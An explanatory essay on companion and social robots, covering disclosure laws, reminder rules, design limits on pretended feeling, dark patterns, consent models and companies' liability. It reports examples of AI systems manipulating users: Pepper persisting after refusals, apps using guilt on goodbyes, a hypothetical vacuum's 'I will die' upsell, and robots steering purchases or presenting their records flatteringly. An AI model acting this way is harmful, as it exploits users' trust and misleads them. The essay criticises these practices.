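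If the explanation is right, a more useful notice would tell people that they can argue with the robot. Martin's robot might say, "I can change this order if you tell me why you don't like it." This would have to be true, because a robot that invited objections and then ignored them would deceive its owner about its abilities and teach her that arguing was pointless.

### Reminding people again and again

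One notice on the first day may not be enough, so some people propose regular reminders. In 2011, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz suggested that the law could require a robot to remind its user continuously that it is only a machine and has no emotions. He worried that people would form one-sided bonds with robots and that companies would use these bonds to sell people things.

Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminding people that a robot is a machine would protect them. They think people might become attached anyway, and that the reminders might spoil the comfort of a robot pet used as therapy. If Hyodol greeted its owner by saying that it had missed her, then added that it cannot miss anyone, she might laugh, or she might feel snubbed by the only thing in the flat that talks to her. An isolated person who already knows that the robot is a machine would learn nothing from the reminder and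 might be hurt by it.

The case for reminders is stronger when a person is about to act on a false belief. A child telling a robot a secret may assume the robot will keep it, as a friend would. A man with mild dementia may have forgotten since yesterday that the robot records him. These people need specific information at that moment, such as "Your mother can listen to this later." A reminder given at fixed intervals will usually come when the person isn't deciding anything.

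Reminders will do less to change responses that don't depend on a belief. If the woman with the rabbit-shaped robot automatically answered it at bedtime, a reminder from the robot that it was only a machine would hardly have helped, since she had already told herself so. The results from the Dutch children fit this, because the explanations changed their ideas about Nao far more than their sense of having company.

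It isn't clear that removing emotional displays would prevent attachment either. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, had eight sessions over four weeks with a Pepper robot acting as a learning companion. Ten met it both with and without emotional behaviour, and a control group of four met only the unemotional version. The emotional behaviour made no apparent difference to how attached people felt or how readily they accepted the robot.

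A study of 14 people could easily miss a real difference, and eight lessons with a robot are very different from living with one. The researchers describe attachment as ranging from low to medium, although they list two participants as highly attached. Still, if people can become attached to a robot that shows no feelings, reminding them that it has none is unlikely to prevent it.

Disclosure therefore works best when someone is mistaken about a fact and would act differently if she knew the truth, as with Martin's ignorance of the supermarket's payments. Disclosure works much less well against the tone of voice, which Martin gives in to even though he knows that a programmer chose it. Someone would have to change the voice, or Martin would have to practise refusing it.

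### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly concentrated on making sure people know that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The duty applies whether or not the system has a body, so it can cover a robot. But the Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, given the circumstances, that they are dealing with AI, and this exception probably covers most robots now on sale.

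Another part of Article 50 could matter more for a companion robot. Anyone who deploys a system that recognises emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data must tell the people exposed to it, no later than the first interaction. This tells them more than "This is AI" does, because it reveals an ability that a friendly face might conceal. An owner would learn on the first day that the robot reads her moods, but the Article doesn't require anyone to tell her what the company does with this a year later.

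Since February 2025, Article 5 of the same Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans can cover robots, and a company can't avoid them by putting a notice on the box. However, they apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that steered a confused man into signing away his savings might well break the law, but one that nudged Martin towards a more expensive brand of soup probably wouldn't.

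California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, defines them by their ability to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes simple voice assistants in stand-alone speakers unless they sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response. A talking robot that did either could fall under the law. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose this, and at least every three hours it must remind the child that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. The law also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

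New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to remind all users that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, but need not do this more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. The law covers companions that simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It isn't limited to companions that exist only on a screen. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts.

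Three hours is a natural interval between reminders for someone who spends an evening typing to a chatbot, but a care robot such as a plush doll may speak for a minute at breakfast and another at noon. If each exchange counts as a separate interaction, its owner will hear once a day that the doll isn't human and never reach the three-hour limit. She may still never be told who receives its recordings.

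China's rules on human-like AI focus more on dependence. The draft the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, which could include a robot. It required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI, to remind them if they showed signs of excessive dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers also had to make it easy to leave, and couldn't design services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or inducing addiction.

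The market for such robots in China may be growing. A Chinese company has reported more than 13,000 advance orders, mostly from lonely and older people, for humanoids that it says can recognise over 20 emotional states, according to *Сидоренко предупредила о риске манипуляций человекоподобными роботами-компаньонами* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The article quotes the law professor Elina Sidorenko as saying that the law still deals with data and consent while the real risk is shifting towards manipulation. Her claim is too sweeping, given the European ban and the Chinese draft, but it describes the American laws fairly well.

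The European Commission has also proposed rules for children that go well beyond disclosure. Zarkos explains that Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. It would address behaviour likely to create emotional dependency and restrict the reuse of what a child said in earlier conversations. Zarkos compared the Article with seven ways in which chatbots form relationships with young people and found safeguards that directly matched four of them, including dependency and compulsive use. The Article doesn't regulate trust or emotional closeness in themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether its safeguards work.

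None of these duties to say "This is AI" would require anyone to tell Martin about the supermarket. Older consumer law may help him more, because the European Union and the United States already restrict hidden advertising. But someone would first have to notice the robot's remark about soup, and a regulator would then have to decide whether it counts as an advertisement. Martin is alone in his kitchen when he hears it, and by then he has stopped listening to the list.

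## How should robots be designed, and what do their makers owe?

A notice does little to protect Martin once he has stopped listening, so somebody would have to change the robot or give the company behind it a reason to behave differently. Berzuk and colleagues set robot designers two goals. The first is congruence, which means that people's beliefs about a robot match what it can do. The second is to preserve people's freedom to decide for themselves, above all whether to deal with the robot at all. These goals are broad, and most of the detailed proposals come from other writers.

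### Looking only as capable as it is

In 2012, Coeckelbergh advised designers to adjust people's expectations of robots. He quoted a 1997 warning from Rosalind Picard, the computer scientist who founded research on emotion in computing, that people might expect humanlike intelligence and understanding from a machine with a personality.

The robot seal Paro follows this advice fairly well. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, also tried robot cats and dogs, but people compared them with real pets and were disappointed. Hardly anyone has held a baby seal, so people have no firm idea of how a robot one should behave.

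People often expect too much of robots because they generalise from one ability to others. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, points out that a human tutor would notice if a child were choking on a toy, but a robot tutor might not. The paper also describes research showing that arms and fingers lead people to think a robot can perceive and learn, while eyelashes, skin and clothing suggest feelings and a sense of right and wrong. The designer of a robot that carries cups could therefore give it arms but no eyelashes.

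Speech raises expectations too. *On Talkwithability. Communicative Affordances and Robotic Deception* counts a robot as deceptive if it signals that it can converse as people do but can't. Robbie, the robot in New Hampshire, avoids this by asking yes-or-no questions. Language models now let robots hold a real conversation, but that creates a new mismatch, because people may expect a robot that talks so well to notice if they are having a stroke, as a person would, when it may not be able to.

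A little evidence suggests that modest claims about robots help. In 2010, Steffi Paepcke and Leila Takayama led 24 people to expect either a lot or a little of a robot dinosaur or an Aibo robot dog, then had them try it. Those who expected little were less disappointed and thought the robot was more competent. This may reassure companies, but the experiment didn't test whether low expectations make people defer less.

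Malle and colleagues doubt that explanations will achieve much. People don't read manuals, and an owner who has grown fond of her robot would find it cruel if someone unscrewed its head to show her the wiring. The robot can also tell its owner when she asks for something it is unable or forbidden to do. She then learns about the limit when it matters, though too many of these messages may interrupt what she is doing or make her suspect a fault.

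Berzuk and colleagues accept that some mismatch is unavoidable, so they ask designers to weigh the false impressions against the robot's benefits, case by case. Some false impressions are easy to correct. If a robot closes its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps filming, an engineer could make closing the eyelids switch off every camera, though the robot might then miss someone falling. The impression that a robot is glad to see its owner is harder to correct, because it may be the reason she wanted the robot.

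### How much may a robot pretend?

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) offers designers a scale for making this judgement, grading machines by what they claim about themselves.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | No special reason needed |
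| 1 | Some human features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | As the standard for most uses |
| 2 | A will of its own, which it neither confirms nor denies | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as learning or health |
| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" | In rare cases, such as saving a life |

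On this scale, Hyodol reaches Level 3 whenever it says it loves its owner. Babel and colleagues also place the chatbot Replika at Level 3, and say that its makers should have to justify the pretence. They find it debatable whether relieving loneliness is a good enough reason, given the risk of attachment and addiction.

The scale is useful because it makes designers justify each humanlike feature, and many now add such features by default. But it measures what a robot says, not what people believe. In one experiment, a cleaning robot asked people to leave the kitchen so that it could vacuum and then party with them. Babel and colleagues put this joke at Level 3, although it can't have fooled many people. They also think a robot that says "I love to vacuum!" can return to Level 1 by adding that it is only kidding. That seems too lenient, since the Dutch children still felt they had company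 after 14 such corrections.

### Refusing, leaving and pausing

Berzuk and colleagues' second goal is restraint. They argue that designers can't avoid influencing people and should therefore try to anticipate the effects and prevent the most damaging ones.

Designers can start by making a robot easy to refuse. Boxie, a small cardboard robot that MIT researchers built to collect people's stories, often appears in this literature as a warning about cuteness, but it also asked for consent. *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (Hartzog, 2015) notes that Boxie said it was making a film for its laboratory's website and asked people to press a green button to take part or a red one to send it away. The buttons let people refuse without arguing, though they didn't make Boxie less charming.

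If a robot runs a language model, a button can also let its owner refuse without relying on the model to interpret her answer. Pepper once kept trying to persuade someone after two refusals, despite its instructions. A designer could have a separate, simpler program end the subject for the day as soon as the owner presses "no".

Leaving should be as easy as refusing, but some text chatbots make leaving harder. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt, a teasing hint or another emotional tactic. In their experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages, mostly out of curiosity or anger. Robots could be designed to say goodbye without these tactics. Regulators can also enforce easy exit. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle American claims that it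 had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

A company may close while people are still attached to its robots. Embodied, which sold a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing for lack of money. The robots depended on its servers, so parents had to prepare their children for the day Moxie stopped talking. The company later released software that let technically capable owners keep their robots running. A maker that encourages attachment arguably owes its customers, before it sells the first robot, a plan for keeping the robots running if it closes.

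**Pauses** give people time to form their own view. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people and an on-screen AI adviser that suggested how to make meals healthier. Some saw its advice immediately, while others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow bad advice, but they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that helped most.

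A care robot could do something similar by asking "Have you taken your morning tablet?" before it says what it has recorded. If the owner's answer differs from the record, the owner has a reason to check the packet. For purchases, the delay could be longer. Since the 1970s, American rules have given people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and a home robot would also be selling to people in their homes.

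Pauses don't suit every situation. *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhibit in Karlsruhe where visitors considered what a robot should do in four dilemmas. Many of those who wrote about a child running into traffic wanted the robot to stop the child at once. They were more hesitant about a playground fight, where a robot might misread the situation, and often preferred that it give a warning or call a teacher. The visitors left only 65 notes and used the colour-coding inconsistently, so nobody can tell how common each opinion was. Still, it is sensible to distinguish between these cases, and a robot should act fast when delay is dangerous and the facts are plain, but wait when someone has to interpret a relationship.

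### Reviewing what people have handed over

Some visitors in Karlsruhe feared that people would become lazy or lose the ability to solve problems if they relied on robots. Regular reviews could help people notice this early. Each task a robot takes over could have an end date, so that after three months Martin's robot would stop ordering his food unless he renewed the arrangement. Before he decided, the robot would show him a short summary of what it had done, such as "I suggested the choir 31 times and calling Frank twice."

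The account should go to Martin on paper, or to someone he trusts, because a robot can present its own record flatteringly. With expiry dates, a man who forgets to renew may find the cupboard empty, so tablet reminders should continue until somebody has spoken to him. No published study appears to have tested this kind of review with owners of social robots.

Another idea is to present robots as peers instead of authorities. Saunderson and Nejat's experiment supports this if the aim is to avoid resentment, but their Pepper robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. A robot presented as a peer may therefore need more safeguards, because people notice an order and can object to it but can easily accept a peer's suggestion without much thought.

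### Consent as a data structure

A robot that must respect consent needs some way to represent it. Website software already records which uses of data a visitor has allowed, but Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, argues that machines working alongside people should also be able to work out when they need consent, from whom, and what it changes.

Apeiron's model defines an instance of consent as a set of five components:

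*C* = (giver, receiver, norms, goal, action)

The norms must include at least one *authorisation*, which sets the conditions for using something that belongs to the giver, and one *commitment* by the receiver to bring something about in return. If Martin is the giver and the robot the receiver, the action might be ordering groceries. The authorisation might let the robot spend £40 a week of his money until the end of June, and the robot's commitment would be to ensure he has enough to eat.

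Consent begins when the two sides negotiate these norms or when the owner of the resource sets them. It ends if the authorisation expires, someone withdraws, the receiver achieves the goal, or anyone breaks a norm. This improves on a box that a user ticks once, because it specifies when consent ends.

By design, the model fixes only the beginning and end of an arrangement, so the robot can adapt if, say, a shop is closed. But this also leaves the robot free to choose soup every week from a supermarket that pays for recommendations, since Martin would still have enough to eat. To prevent this, somebody would have to think of adding a norm against paid recommendations.

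A deeper difficulty is that Apeiron's model requires consent only when a machine would use something that belongs to another party, such as a car or a calendar. That includes Martin's money but not his opinion of Frank. The robot needs no access to anything of his to remark that he sounds tired. The model also records that Martin agreed, but not whether he understood or whether he agreed reluctantly, in the way Sarathy and colleagues describe. It covers only two parties so far, although a household robot may involve a daughter, a visitor and a manufacturer. Apeiron plans to compare the model with people's intuitions about consent and to extend it to larger groups.

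Babel and colleagues propose that the robot obtain consent in conversation. It would explain who has a stake in it, what it is meant to achieve, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, and go through examples with the user. People could ask questions, which they can't do with a form. However, a robot's charm could influence whether people consent to being charmed by it. A nurse or relative could instead go through the same examples with them before they meet the robot.

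### Dark patterns

Web designers use the term *dark pattern* for a feature, such as a pale grey cancel button, that pushes people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Robots can have physical dark patterns. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand something to a person but can't take it back, so the person has to keep it. A shop could use such a robot to press samples on customers. A designer could prevent this by giving the robot a tray where people can return items.

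*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) extends the idea to social cues. A *social dark pattern* uses these cues to manipulate people by producing emotions or false beliefs in them, particularly in ways or for purposes they don't know about or haven't agreed to. A *social anti-pattern* is a social cue that a designer has applied badly or in the wrong place, such as when a robot greets mourners with a cheerful song. An anti-pattern calls for better design, but a company may intend the effects of a dark pattern.

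Removing such a pattern might make a robot less persuasive. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, a Nao robot tried to change people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It was much more persuasive when it said "it would make me happy if you used my guess" than when it reported what its vision system had counted. The appeal to its happiness was still the worse line, because only the count gave people a reason to change their guess.

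Cuteness is harder to classify. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued in 2019 that the cute look of home robots is a dark pattern, because it offers immediate pleasure, discourages deliberate choice and draws out emotions that a company can record. Their argument is strongest for robots that transmit data. It applies less to a robotic cushion with a tail, which may be just as cute but sends no data.

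Aroyo and colleagues argue that a robot may deceive people through its maker's negligence, without any intent to deceive, and that responsible designers must allow for the human tendency to see minds in machines. A company could test a questionable feature by leaving it out for half of its customers. If customers with the feature buy more but later regret more of their purchases, the feature benefits the company at their expense.

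### Principles and standards

In 2010, two British research councils brought together a group of experts who wrote five principles for robots. The fourth describes robots as manufactured artefacts whose machine nature should be transparent. The group was thinking of someone who becomes attached to a robot pet and then hears from the manufacturer that the pet has needs that cost money.

The principles allow the illusion because a robot pet can comfort people who can't look after an animal. But under them, everyone should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what a robot is and what its makers built it to do. The fifth principle adds that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for it.

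A robot could have a similar curtain, a switch that makes it drop its character and answer in a flat voice. An article by a roboticist in The Conversation lists four questions a user could then ask: who sets the robot's mandate, what its objectives are, which approaches it can use, and what data it can access. Martin might need only the answer to the first.

Engineers have also written standards. Under BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 and revised in 2023, designers handle ethical harm much as they handle electric shock. They identify hazards, such as deception or addiction, estimate the risk and reduce it. IEEE 7014, published by an international engineering association in 2024, covers "emulated empathy", its term for machines detecting, responding to or simulating emotions. It therefore applies to the emotional behaviour of companion robots, which older safety standards did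 not cover.

Both standards are voluntary, and neither can settle how much affection is too much. An individual customer can't make a manufacturer follow them, but a large buyer, such as a town that orders several hundred dolls, may be able to.

### The bar and its customer

Berzuk and colleagues look to the law of negligence for a stronger duty. In *Menow v Jordan House*, a Canadian case from the 1970s, a hotel served Menow, a regular customer, until he was drunk, although its staff knew his habits. They then put him out at night beside a busy road, where a car hit him. The Supreme Court of Canada divided the loss equally among the hotel, the driver and Menow.

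Berzuk and colleagues argue that a company that uses a robot's social charm to lower people's guard should accept a responsibility similar to a bar's. A bar profits from selling something that weakens its customers' judgement, so the law doesn't leave them to protect themselves entirely. Berzuk and colleagues leave open whether the duty belongs to the robot's makers or to its programming. It makes more sense to place it on the makers, since a program can't pay damages or be deterred by a lawsuit.

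The analogy fits some robots better than others. A barman can see that a customer is swaying, while the maker of a simple robot pet doesn't know how its owners are doing. But a company whose robot records sleep and mood may know more about a customer's state than any barman, and the more data it collects, the harder it is to claim that it couldn't have known how the customer was doing.

It also matters who serves the drink. In 2006, the same court decided that private hosts don't generally owe a duty to people whom a drunken guest injures on the road. One reason was that hosts, unlike bars, don't profit from the drinking. By the same reasoning, Martin's daughter would owe much less for giving him the robot than the company would for selling it.

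Courts would still struggle with the harm, because Martin has lost touch with a friend, whereas Menow had physical injuries. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, cover software and allow compensation for medically recognised damage to mental health. That might help someone who has a breakdown after an update changes her companion's personality, but it wouldn't help Martin, who isn't ill.

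### Unfair and deceptive robots

Regulators can enforce consumer law before anyone is injured. Hartzog, an American law professor, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, should take the lead in regulating consumer robots.

Deception is the simpler problem because the law already forbids companies to mislead reasonable customers about things that matter to their decisions. This rule has long covered rigged demonstrations. The FTC once accused Volvo of reinforcing its car for an advertisement in which a monster truck crushed the other cars but not the Volvo. Some robot makers have posted videos that speed up a robot's movements or show abilities it doesn't have yet. Acting against such videos would correct false beliefs before anyone bought the robot.

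Hartzog imagines a later model of Rocco, his family's robot vacuum cleaner, that has a cute face and has served the family for years. One day it coughs, looks up at him and says that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. A reasonable adult knows that a vacuum cleaner can't die, so the plea may not count as deceptive, but it might still be unfair. The FTC has objected to sellers who take a household appliance apart for inspection and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract, because the owner then can't decide freely. Hartzog admits that exploiting affection is much harder to define, and calls this the murkiest area for regulators.

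Existing rules on *negative-option* selling, in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay, may be more useful to Martin. His robot asks him each week, but he has stopped listening and says yes automatically, so a regulator could reasonably be as suspicious of his yes as of silence.

Regulators have found it easier to deal with data than with feelings. When the FTC pursued the toy-robot maker Apitor in 2025, its complaint was about children's location data. Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, welcomes Hartzog's account of what the FTC can do but argues that robots will need many regulators and that naming one as the best could be counterproductive. Care dolls support her point. A woman who gets one from the town hall hasn't bought anything, so her protection may depend more on the welfare department than on a consumer agency.

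### A duty of loyalty

Hartzog and another law professor, Neil Richards, have since proposed a broader *duty of loyalty*. A company that invites people to trust it with their information would have to act in their best interests, and couldn't design its products to work against them. Lawyers and doctors already have duties of this kind. Their proposal is similar to Danaher's view that a company takes on some of a friend's duties when it sells a robot as a companion.

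American law has a narrow rule of this kind for financial products. Companies may not take unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on them to act in her interests. If the rule covered robots, Martin's supermarket deal would probably violate it, even if the terms of service disclosed the deal, because he relies on the robot to choose his food.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to a similar proposal in 2019. Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, so they can't also be loyal to users if the business depends on keeping those users hooked. A duty of loyalty to users would therefore have to rule out some ways of making money. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to sell Martin's attention to a supermarket, but it still has a strong reason to make the robot hard to give up.

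### What the measures would cost

Many of these measures could be called paternalistic. A competent woman may know that a company wrote her doll's lines and still want to hear it say that it missed her. HRI Value Compass warns that a system meant to help can restrict its user's choices, and so can a safeguard. Pauses and reviews interfere less than a ban on Level 3 speech, because she can still get what she wants. Designers could also let owners choose how affectionate a robot is, starting from a reserved setting. The objection doesn't apply to rules on secret payments, since nobody loses freedom by knowing who pays for the advice.

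Some people might benefit less from a tutor or companion robot that kept reminding them it has no will of its own. Babel and colleagues cite doubts about whether such a robot would still work. But emotional displays may matter less than designers assume. In the small study by van Maris and colleagues, residents of retirement villages accepted the robot Pepper about as readily when it didn't display emotion. Before making a robot display emotion for the sake of therapy, a maker should have to show that the therapy works worse without it.

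Commercial pressure may be the greatest obstacle. Malle and colleagues note that developers have contracts to fulfil and funders to please, while journalists and politicians also want good news about technology. A maker that described its robot modestly could lose sales to one that didn't. The market provides some correction. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to abandon an app, especially if the language was needy or coercive. But this deters makers only if customers notice the manipulation and can bear to leave. Babel and colleagues accept that appeals to designers' consciences won't reach every company, and call for legislation.

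### Which measure for which failure

Four things can go wrong between a person and a robot. She may hold a false belief about it, respond to it automatically whatever she believes, or drift into an arrangement she never considered. The robot may also serve someone whose interests conflict with hers.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Modest appearance, honest advertising, a curtain to lift | False belief | The urge to answer a friendly voice |
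| No pleas or claims of feeling, a "no" button, the owner's own answer first | Automatic response | Habits that form without any pressure |
| End dates, periodic review, consent that expires | Gradual drift | Steering within what she has authorised |
| Easy exit and a plan for the company's closure | Drift that has become hard to reverse | Influence on people who don't want to leave |
| A duty of care like a bar's | Exploitation of a weakness the company knows about | Harms that courts don't recognise |
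| A ban on hidden payments, a duty of loyalty | Conflict of interest | Honest mistakes and well-meant steering |

A measure can therefore work as intended and still miss the problem. The woman who feels rude if she ignores her robot rabbit at bedtime needs a robot that doesn't start conversations late at night, not a curtain to lift.

Conflicts of interest should probably be addressed first, because the company controls most of the other measures. It decides how long a pause lasts, what the review shows and where the "no" button goes. As long as it earns money when Martin's attention lapses, it has a reason to design each measure badly.
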